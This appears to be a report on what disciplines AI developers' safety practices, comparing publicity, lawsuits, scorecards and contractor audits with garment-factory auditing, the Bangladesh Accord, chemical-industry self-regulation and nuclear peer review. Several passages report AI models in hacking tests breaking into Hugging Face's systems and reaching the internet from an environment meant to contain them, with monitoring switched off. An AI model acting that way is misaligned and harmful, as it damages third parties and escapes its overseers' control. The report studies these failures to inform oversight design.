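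A company can fear legal action before it receives a legal threat. Breaking into someone's computers invites a lawsuit, and OpenAI was already under investigation. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the June subpoena covered advertising and how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), so a new legal problem could also have put off investors. Legal and reputational fears are hard to separate at such a moment because investors would value the shares less for either reason.

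The FTC's demands came too late to explain the summer's repairs, but they may influence what developers do next. Each company's demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A month earlier, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that a developer whose hacking tests lead to real break-ins should be liable for the harm. The same week, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, but that case concerns young users and mental health, so it is not evidence of legal pressure over testing.

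Laws specifically about safety promises have been a weaker threat. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic complied with the law through a separate document, much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's more detailed promises were never legally binding.

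The legal explanation fits the earlier cases less well. OpenAI dropped its exit clauses before any regulator had publicly acted, and Google published its card months before a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. Publicity alone seems to have been enough to produce the easy fixes. The company that made the one difficult fix faced publicity, legal danger and danger to its own systems at the same time, so we can't tell whether publicity alone would have been enough.

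### Who left

A few prominent employees have left over safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned, complaining that safety had come second to new products. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, left in the autumn of 2026. Moskovsky Komsomolets quotes him as writing that the company rushes from one launch to the next and can't take the care that safety requires. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned shortly before, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

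These departures have been few. Robinson considered the Hugging Face break-in typical of the industry, and an employee who believes that has little reason to move to a competitor. Far more employees have protested without leaving. Over 1,000 people at the leading companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to find ways to slow AI development if it became too fast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

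Public exposure may also have given OpenAI's staff more influence. Before the break-in, two employees warned about monitoring, and executives told them to keep to the schedule. In the autumn, the company postponed a model after researchers raised concerns. Two episodes prove little, and the warnings may have differed in seriousness, but managers would find it harder to dismiss a warning after their decision to ignore the previous one had made the front page.

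The evidence that customers left is much weaker. Press coverage of the break-ins describes investigations, angry politicians and protesters outside OpenAI's office, but no large customer publicly cancelling a contract. Some customers may have moved work elsewhere without announcing it.

Even the victim, Hugging Face, joined OpenAI's programme for trusted security users, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. In the one documented case of a user switching models, the user switched away from the cautious developer. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack and turned to a Chinese model when they refused to help. Six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI was promoting Astra for cyber defence, which it regards as an important source of revenue.

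### What scorecards measure

Most customers can't follow cases like these one by one, so some researchers grade the developers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, most of them made in 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two people independently answered each question for each company. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

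The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored 66% or more, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Public attention could explain this gap, since the Forum's members are among the most closely watched AI companies. But the members also have larger safety teams, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that barely develop models of their own.

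Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so Vox's articles about OpenAI's exit agreements couldn't lower the company's score. A company earned its point for taking a suitable step even if its other conduct contradicted that step. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate document. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, which could reflect poor security or a sensible reluctance to describe their security measures.

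The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, uses a wider range of evidence. The institute gathered material on nine companies under 37 headings, including press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Only five companies answered the survey, and answering it was one of the 37 headings. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers that let customers download and adapt their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

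The institute openly aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", as its two-page summary puts it. If the pressure works, scores should rise. Seven companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
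| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Six of the seven improved, but the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, and the institute changed some of the headings in between. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and pointed out that more of them now answer it. But answering a survey also takes little effort, so we would expect companies to do it even if the index had no effect on expensive decisions.

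The index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June. By then, OpenAI's models had already reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent this, and some of its staff had noticed. The reviewers could not have known, since companies would not normally disclose in a system card or survey reply that a monitoring system was switched off or that executives had told worried employees to hurry.

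### Shortcuts that nobody took

A list of scandals like this one leaves out the shortcuts that companies avoided to protect their reputations. Accounts from inside the companies are one of the few ways to learn about those shortcuts.

Karnofsky writes in his essay that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, he often heard colleagues object to a proposed change because the company would have to explain it in the next update. He also believes that the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with such weapons than it otherwise would have. Under the new policy, he expects missed goals to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. The performance reviews matter because the people who made the decision would then bear some of the consequences.

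He has an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic's policies work, and he admits he can't be confident the new goals will be as effective as the old commitments. Still, his examples are specific, and they concern work that took effort and irritated some customers but didn't stop development. He reports no case in which Anthropic gave up a launch to avoid embarrassment.

One developer's exposure can also lead another to check its own work. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Anthropic audited 141,006 hacking tests only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The audit found the break-ins that occurred during tests involving Irregular. The earliest was in April, so the same audit in May would have found it.

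## What factory supply chains show about watching distant suppliers

Most of Anthropic's customers had probably never heard of Irregular before the break-ins. Similarly, shoppers know Nike but not the factories that make its shoes. If people die behind a locked fire exit, newspapers name the brand, so the brand has a reason to police suppliers the public has never heard of. Clothing brands have tried to do this since the 1990s, and there is much more evidence on how well it worked than there is for AI developers and their contractors.

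### From the campaign to the factory floor

Pressure on a factory usually starts far away, when a campaign group publishes workers' testimony, newspapers repeat it, and the brand's managers worry about sales. The managers write a code of conduct and send auditors to check that suppliers follow it. The purchasing department, which decides where orders go, then has to favour the factories that comply.

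Little of the public pressure on a brand may reach its factories. *Nike in Indonesia*, an article in the magazine Dissent, describes contractors who cared little about Nike's public relations problems and cut their prices to win big orders. Buyers knew what everything cost to make, which helped them push prices down further. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a supplier that earns only the competitive price has no future premium to protect.

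A brand's own deadlines can also cause the shortcuts that its auditors are supposed to catch. Suppose a brand orders 20,000 shirts for 1 June, then raises the order to 30,000 in May without moving the date. The factory can turn down the extra work, make its staff work all night, or send 10,000 shirts to a workshop that the brand has never inspected. Plambeck and Taylor, in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, point out that even a supplier that follows the code may pass orders to unauthorised subcontractors. The auditor then inspects a well-run factory but not the workshop where some of the shirts are sewn.

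A factory also has to believe that a failing grade will lose it orders. Amengual and Distelhorst studied the grades that the clothing company Gap gave its suppliers. According to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), they found that a failing grade improved a factory's compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. If the compliance team fails a factory but the purchasing team orders as much as last year, the factory learns that the grade doesn't affect its orders.

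### Higher pay in Indonesia

In Indonesia, public pressure on Nike, Adidas and Reebok did affect the factories that made their shoes and clothes. Major newspapers published almost nothing about Indonesian sweatshops in 1990, but coverage grew steadily until 1996. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, found that anti-sweatshop campaigns led to large wage increases at the targeted factories and had no significant effect on employment.

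Their earlier article, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), explains how they measured this. Using a government survey of nearly every manufacturing plant in the country, they compared foreign-owned and exporting clothing, textile and shoe plants in the districts where campaigners had concentrated their efforts with similar plants elsewhere. Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 20% to 25% more in the targeted districts. Skilled workers there had no such gain, which makes it less likely that a local boom explains the difference. If plants elsewhere also raised pay for fear of being targeted next, the true effect was larger than this estimate.

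The 2010 article reports lower profits, less investment and more closures among smaller plants. An earlier version of the research, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), found that targeted plants were more likely to close, but that surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. Those new jobs may not have gone to the people who lost theirs.

But higher pay cost the brands little. Harrison and Scorse cite a 1998 figure from Nike that put factory labour at about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe, or $3.60, so a 25% raise would add 90 cents. They doubt that campaigns would work as well in industries with thin margins and no famous brands. In the AI cases, too, developers mostly made the repairs that cost them little. Outsiders can also check pay fairly easily, since any worker can tell a campaigner what she earns, but she may not know whether the factory's wiring is dangerous.

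### What Nike's own audits achieved

Nike responded to the campaigns by building a large inspection programme. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, analysed its audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. They concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results, despite Nike's considerable effort and spending.

One possible reason is that an audit lists a factory's faults without removing their causes. Nike later encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delays. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries. Failures to meet labour standards, mostly on pay and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points at factories that adopted lean methods, but health and safety did not improve.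 Better planning may reduce the need for overtime, but factories still have to spend money on safety features such as fire escapes.

When a supplier takes shortcuts because it is badly organised, helping it may achieve more than threatening it. But a brand that cares mainly about fires can't rely on better planning to prevent them.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed nearly 300 workers. The factory was certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions set by the nonprofit Social Accountability International. RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued the certificate on 20 August, three weeks before the fire, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, report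 that two inspectors had visited and that the certificate meant the factory met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety.

The buyer, a German clothing chain called KiK, had also had the factory checked. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said that independent auditors had returned until they had no fire-safety findings left. They did four audits in all, the last in December 2011. KiK also said that it had placed its orders in good faith.

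Workers described the factory differently. One told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, that it had fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Others told the New York Times that managers had forced them to lie to foreign buyers' auditors, according to WSR Network, which promotes worker-led monitoring. A Pakistani investigation later linked the fire to an extortion demand made to the factory's owners, so the auditors may not have missed its cause. But officials also said the exits were locked and many windows barred, which probably made the fire much deadlier.

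It was also hard to say who had failed. The Clean Clothes Campaign reports that a subcontractor of RINA carried out the audit. A shopper who wanted to punish someone could have blamed the factory, the subcontractor, RINA, Social Accountability International or KiK, and KiK could point to the certificate in its defense. An AI developer that hires a testing firm has a similar excuse if something goes wrong.

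Seven months later the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Boudreau notes that many large buyers were already monitoring their suppliers in Bangladesh. Several factories shared the building, and an auditor who checks pay slips and fire extinguishers on one floor learns little about whether the whole building is structurally sound.

### How stricter audits can backfire

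After disasters like these, brands come under pressure to audit more often and more strictly. Plambeck and Taylor built a mathematical model to find out when that makes things worse. In their model, a supplier can spend money on care, which makes the factory safer, or on hiding, which makes an audit less likely to reveal that it is unsafe. Examples of hiding in a Newswise summary of the research include a second set of records, concealed waste pipes and coached workers.

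Let r be the chance that the factory is safe, h the chance that its hiding works, and a the chance that the auditor would catch an unsafe factory that hid nothing. The supplier fails the audit with probability

a × (1 − r) × (1 − h)

A supplier can pass an audit by being safe or by hiding its problems, and the more it does of one, the less it gains from the other. A stricter audit makes both more worthwhile, so at first the supplier does more of each. But as its hiding becomes more effective, it gains less from being safe, and eventually making audits stricter leads it to take less care.

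Some invented numbers show where the turning point comes. Suppose an order brings the supplier $100,000 in profit, which it loses if it fails the audit. Making the factory completely safe would cost $100,000, and making the hiding certain to work would cost $50,000. Going halfway costs only a quarter as much in either case, because the supplier takes the cheapest steps first. These are the supplier's most profitable choices:

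| Audit would catch an unsafe factory that hid nothing | Factory is safe | Hiding works | Factory fails the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8% | 18% | 15% |
| 40% | 13% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% | 51% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% | 71% | 21% |

With these costs, a stricter audit makes the factory less safe when hiding works more than half the time. If a brand moved from the third row to the fourth, its factories would become more dangerous but fewer would fail the audit, so its managers might well conclude that the audits were working.

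Paying the supplier less can then make the factory safer. If the profit on the order falls to $75,000 in the last row, the chance that the factory is safe goes back up to 15%, because the supplier has less to gain from faking a pass. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* therefore qualifies the argument of Klein and Leffler, who assumed that customers always learn about cheating. If the supplier can hide the cheating, a more valuable contract also gives it more reason to deceive the buyer. In terms of the inequality for when a shortcut is worth taking, a larger L leads the supplier to spend more on reducing d.

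Publicising bad audit reports can backfire in the same way, and so can penalising suppliers that harm workers or try to deceive an auditor. A better approach in this example is to make hiding more expensive. If hiding that was certain to succeed cost $75,000 instead of $50,000, the chance of a safe factory in the last row would double to 24%. The Newswise summary suggests hotlines on which employees can report hazards, since a manager can't hide a hotline on the day of the audit.

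Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that real suppliers are past the turning point. Ali Enterprises fits this pattern if the workers' accounts are right. Some auditors may also see problems and not report them. Short, Toffel and Hugill found in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that auditors listed fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, European brands signed an agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was legally binding, so the unions could take a brand to arbitration. Boudreau reports that several American retailers refused to sign because of the arbitration clause and because unions were involved. These retailers formed a separate group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

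The brands agreed to this binding contract under intense public pressure, but it still applies after the pressure and news coverage fade. By June 2024, 184 brands and retailers had signed the current version, according to the International Accord (2024).

The Accord also dealt with the problem that most factories sell to several brands. Suppose a factory needs $200,000 of repairs and has eight customers, and losing any one of them would cost it $60,000 in profit before it found a replacement. If only one brand threatens to leave, the factory saves money by letting it go, but if all eight will leave together, the factory would lose $480,000, so it makes the repairs. The Accord sent slow factories notices and warnings, and if a factory still refused, every member stopped buying from it.

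The Bangladesh Accord published a list of factories with their progress on repairs and a second list of suppliers that had not complied, according to the trade publication Just Style. The Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017* (2017) shows that the main list also gave each building's height, whether other factories or businesses shared it, and how many Accord members bought from the factory. Some of these details mattered a great deal because the danger at Rana Plaza was in the building.

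Publishing suppliers' names has disadvantages for a brand acting alone. According to a Georgia Tech summary of theoretical work by Kalkanci and Plambeck, rivals may start using the listed suppliers, leaving less capacity for the brand that published the list. A blacklist of suppliers that failed may also put off responsible factories that aren't sure they would pass. Losing capacity to rivals is probably less of a problem when brands publish together and already share many of their factories.

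Both the Accord and the Alliance excluded some factories. By May 2017 the Accord had terminated 71 of the 1,923 factories it had covered, or just under 4%. The Alliance, whose members bought from between 600 and 700 factories, suspended 179 over five and a half years. It had no agreement with unions, so a group of buyers can evidently exclude suppliers without one. Excluded factories still had some buyers, because the two groups together covered only 60% to 70% of the industry.

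The inspections led to a very large number of repairs. Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain* reported in 2017 that factories had completed 80% of them, although life-threatening hazards remained in too many buildings. A Bangladeshi body took over the inspections in 2020. Its latest figures, in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), cover 1,773 factories at the end of June 2026:

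| | Hazards found | Inspectors confirmed the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First inspection | 95,912 | 81% |
| Later inspections | 60,413 | 81% |
| Total | 156,325 | 81% |

Inspectors had confirmed about 127,000 repairs. The factories reported 88% of repairs as done, including about 11,000 that inspectors had yet to confirm. The similar percentages in 2017 and 2026 don't show that progress stopped, because inspectors kept adding new hazards to the list and the method of calculation changed in 2026.

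There is no comparison group of similar factories without inspections, and the Bangladeshi government was also pressing for repairs. Still, most of these factories probably would not have fixed so much so soon if no customer had insisted. KiK's auditors returned to Ali Enterprises until they had nothing left to report, while inspectors who returned to factories in Bangladesh found another 60,000 hazards, nearly two-fifths of the total.

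About 30,000 hazards still had no confirmed repair, 13 years after Rana Plaza.

### An experiment with safety committees

Boudreau tested the effect of enforcement more directly, with the Alliance instead of the Accord. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee made up of equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. Owners resisted the law, the state barely enforced it, and few factories complied.

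In 2017 Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories that had, at least formally, a committee. The Alliance trained four committee members at each for two days, agreed a plan of action, and monitored the factory closely for six months. The factory had two or three days after every required activity to send proof, and the Alliance warned that repeatedly failing to send it would move the factory towards suspension. The other 43 factories went through the programme only after the study.

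| Outcome after about five months | Effect of enforcement |
| --- | --- |
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Index of physical safety and awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers seeking care at the factory clinic | Down 15% to 16% |
| Injuries in the official register | Slightly up |
| Wages and employment | No detectable harm |

A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move a typical factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. The improvement is small, but the comparison factories were also under the Alliance's normal supervision, including its building inspections. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra enforcement, not the whole effect of being watched by powerful buyers. The rise in recorded injuries was in minor ones, probably because workers reported more of them. Productivity did not fall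 noticeably.

Nearly all the benefit went to well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. Both faced the same threat of losing orders, so that threat isn't enough if managers don't know how to run a safer factory. After about ten months, the factories in the programme were still more compliant, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

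Nobody died at the 84 factories during the research, so the study can't show whether committees prevent disasters like the one in Karachi. The Alliance also helped pay for the research, but had no right to review or block the results.

### Many factories, few testing firms

A brand that drops a shirt factory can find another one, but it may still be worse off. *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks* (Zhang, Aydin and Parker, 2019) analyses a buyer that must either drop a supplier that fails an audit or help it improve, and dropping it leaves the remaining suppliers with less competition. Only a few firms can test an advanced AI model for dangerous hacking skills. A contractor that does this testing knows that a developer that dropped it might have to delay a launch or release the model with less testing.

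A contractor with so few customers would find the threat of immediate dismissal frightening but not very believable. The Accord's sequence of repairs, warnings and finally exclusion would suit AI testing better. For example, a contractor with an unsealed test network could lose its hacking tests until an inspector confirmed the repair, but keep the rest of its work. This would also suit a young firm whose engineers lack the skills to fix the problem alone, as managers at the weaker factories in Boudreau's study may have lacked them.

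Developers that use the same testing firm could share inspections of it. At present, each might hope that another has checked whether the test network is sealed. To share inspections, they would have to tell each other which contractors they use, and the scarcity of good contractors again discourages this. Just as a clothing brand that reveals a good factory may lose some of the factory's capacity to rivals, a developer that reveals a good testing firm could find that a competitor has booked the firm's staff for the month before a launch.

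An inspector can see that a door is locked, but not whether a tester tried hard. AI testing is easier to monitor than clothing production in one respect, because nearly all the work happens on computers. If the developer stored records of every test on its own machines as the test ran, a contractor would struggle to invent three days of work afterwards. That would make violations harder to hide, which in Plambeck and Taylor's model can help where stricter audits make things worse. The inspector would have to keep coming back, since someone could open a sealed network the day after it passes inspection.

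Hotlines might be less useful in AI testing than in garment factories, because a tester who calls one mostly protects strangers. But if she loses her job for reporting, she can probably find another more easily than a seamstress could.

The biggest difference is that an AI developer would mainly have to give up time, not money. Nike could raise Indonesian workers' pay for less than a dollar a shoe. A developer in a race could easily afford a testing firm's fee but may be unwilling to wait weeks for the testing. If it allows five days for a job that needs three weeks, the developer is the one taking the shortcut, and auditing the contractor won't fix that. The Accord placed obligations on the brands as well as the factories. An AI version could guarantee testers a minimum period with each model and let them take the developer to arbitration if it gave them less.

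## How the number of firms and a shared reputation change incentives

A campaign group could investigate the testing practices of every leading AI developer within a year, but not those of every firm that supplies them with workers and data. The number of firms therefore affects the chance of detection, separately from how much outsiders can see of each firm. Los Angeles has thousands of restaurants, but they display hygiene grades in their windows, whereas only a few firms test AI models for hacking skills, and these may go unnamed.

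### Too few investigators

Suppose journalists, campaigners and regulators can together investigate M firms a year in an industry of N firms. If they choose firms at random and find every shortcut at the ones they investigate, a firm that takes a shortcut has an M/N chance of being caught that year.

Take a group of contractors that can each save $100,000 with a shortcut. If outsiders detect it, there is an 80% chance that they blame the right contractor, which then loses $600,000 of future business. (The proportions are the same as for the developer that launched three weeks early.) With five investigations a year, the outcome depends on the size of the group:

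| Contractors | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does the shortcut pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | $480,000 | No |
| 50 | 10% | $48,000 | Yes |
| 500 | 1% | $4,800 | Yes |

Deterrence stops when the number of firms reaches 24 and the expected loss falls to $100,000. Restoring deterrence would take 11 investigations a year with 50 firms, or 105 with 500.

Better records would be cheaper than more investigators. If a shortcut leaves evidence for three years instead of one, a contractor in a group of 50 has a 27% chance of being investigated in that time, which is enough to deter the contractor from taking the shortcut.

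Real investigators choose firms for a reason, such as fame or a tip, rather than at random. If reporters visit only the five most famous contractors, the other 45 face no risk of exposure. If they follow tips, which lead mostly to firms that took shortcuts, the risk to each offender depends on how many others there are. Five investigations can expose every offender if three of the 50 firms take shortcuts, but only a tenth of them if all 50 do. With the figures above, a shortcut is profitable only if more than 24 firms take one, so the same 50 firms could settle into general honesty or general cheating. A group of 20 could not settle into cheating, because each offender would face at least a 25% chance of detection. The economist Raaj Sah proposed a similar theory of crime in 1991. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains in a footnote that, in Sah's theory, each additional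 criminal lowers the risk for the others if the police budget is fixed.

M/N can also understate deterrence, since firms learn from what happens to others, as employers did from OSHA's press releases.

### Sharing a name with other firms

A shopper who bites into a mealy Washington apple doesn't know who grew it, so she thinks worse of Washington apples in general. The growers have a collective reputation. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, modelled a group of N identical firms whose price depends on the group's average past quality. Each firm pays the full cost of its own quality, while the benefit goes to everyone. In the long run, each firm chooses a quality at which

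p′ = (1 + rN/k) × c′

Here c′ is the cost of a small improvement, p′ is how much the price would rise if the whole group made it, r is the discount rate and k is the speed at which buyers learn about quality. Suppose r is 10% and k is 0.5 a year. A single firm stops improving when another dollar spent on quality would raise the price by $1.20. With ten firms, each stops when another dollar spent by every firm would raise the price by $3, and with 100 firms, by $21. If buyers learned one-fifth as fast, the $21 would become $101. Buyers are likely to learn slowly about the quality of safety testing, because a careless test may have no visible consequence for years.

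This result holds only if buyers can't trace a product to its maker. If they can, each firm earns the full return on its own quality, regardless of the group's size. Better traceability therefore solves the problem of a shared name, but it doesn't fix a shortage of investigators.

Winfree and McCluskey show that a minimum standard can leave every firm in the group better off, because it stops each from free-riding on the others' good work. But the standard has to cover what buyers care about. Washington's grading system rewarded apples for colour, shape and size but mostly ignored taste, and the state's famous Red Delicious came to fetch the lowest prices. Instead of a standard, the firms could threaten to lower their own quality for a while if anyone cheats. That might work for apples, but with safety tests it would mean that all the other firms responded to one careless firm by testing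 less carefully too.

Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Economics of Collective Brands* that a shared name can also motivate firms too small to build a reputation alone, because it gives buyers more information about past quality. A data contractor that no customer has heard of might take more care to keep a respected certificate than to protect its own name.

### How a bad name can outlast the firms that earned it

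In Tirole's model, clients know only part of a supplier's record, so they also judge it by what they know about its group. Suppose there are 100 testing contractors: 30 are always careful, 10 are always careless, and 60 are careful only if it is profitable. If a contractor has been careless in the past, clients have a 50% chance of finding out.

If the 60 behave well, only five careless firms have clean records, so 90 of the 95 firms with clean records deserve trust. If the 60 behave badly, 35 careless firms have clean records, and only 30 of the 65 firms with clean records (46%) deserve trust. Clients who want to be at least 60% sure of a firm before giving it important work will then hire nobody for that work, so the 60 have no reason to keep their records clean.

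One bad year can permanently push a group from the good state into the bad one. Firms that cut corners that year already have a bad record, so they have less to lose by continuing. Clients also distrust new firms because they can't tell them from the old ones. Suppose cutting corners saves a new firm $20,000 a year, while a clean record would be worth $50,000 a year once clients trust the group again. If the firm values each year at 90% of the one before, nine years of suspicion are enough to make cutting corners the better choice from the start. If every new firm reasons this way, clients never regain their trust in the group. A one-year crackdown doesn't help, because firms go back to cutting corners when it ends.

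Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law. It also depends on clients not knowing how long a supplier has been in business. A developer can easily look up when a testing firm opened, so the trap should be weaker for AI contractors than for officials in a corrupt customs service.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

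The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that its roughly 180 members had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own pollution targets. Companies assessed their own progress and did not need anyone outside to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

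King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies, adjusting for toxicity, plant size and type of production. Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved no faster, and in some estimates more slowly. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. The study suggests that membership hid poor performance by making careless and careful companies look alike.

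Later estimates of the programme's effect differ by type of harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. With a second method, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents.

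The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own staff and leaves no doubt about where it happened, while pollution mostly affects strangers and mixes with what other plants release. A company that cared only about itself would therefore have used the codes to prevent accidents and neglected the parts on pollution.

The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Certifiers may have had little to add because, according to Quality Digest, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements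 by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to inspect each other's plants. In 2010, 26 utilities ran 66 sites. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, some of them borrowed from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. INPO graded the sites from 1 to 5, and once a year its president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

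Each site had a one-in-two chance of one of these inspections in any year. The inspections were expensive. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or $1.5 million a site. At that price, inspecting the nearly 3,000 chemical plants in the accident study would have cost about $4.4 billion a year, although most would need far less attention than a reactor.

The public never saw the grades. The consultancy StoneTurn, summarising Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the annual meeting "management by embarrassment". In 1985 a report commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants, and this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. The chief executives therefore worried about their standing with a couple of dozen well-informed peers, while the public judged nuclear power as a whole.

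Tirole describes the same arrangement inside a single company. Someone who buys a badly built car blames the brand because she doesn't know who assembled it. The carmaker knows more about its workers and can dismiss the careless ones. Similarly, the public judged the nuclear industry as a whole, and INPO passed that pressure on to individual plants.

The case that established INPO's power involved both the federal regulator and the threat of lost jobs. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on duty. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the problems continued until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Claims Journal's *Nuclear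 Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) nevertheless credits INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not to federal authority or penalties.

Insurance adds further pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer can look at the grades, charges the best plants less, and would consider dropping a utility that left INPO.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with peer pressure, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive interviewed for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. The inspections also missed severe corrosion on the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which came to light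 in 2002. GAO, the US government's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* reports that the corrosion had gone on for several years, and that the regulator announced the plant's rating as a top performer on the same day that it reported how bad the damage was.

### Why the two schemes differed

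| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities (2010) |
| Could a firm stay out? | Yes, and most did | In practice, no |
| Who checked? | Each company checked itself | Visiting teams |
| Who learned the result? | The association | Every chief executive |
| What backed it up? | Expulsion, never used | The regulator and the insurer |

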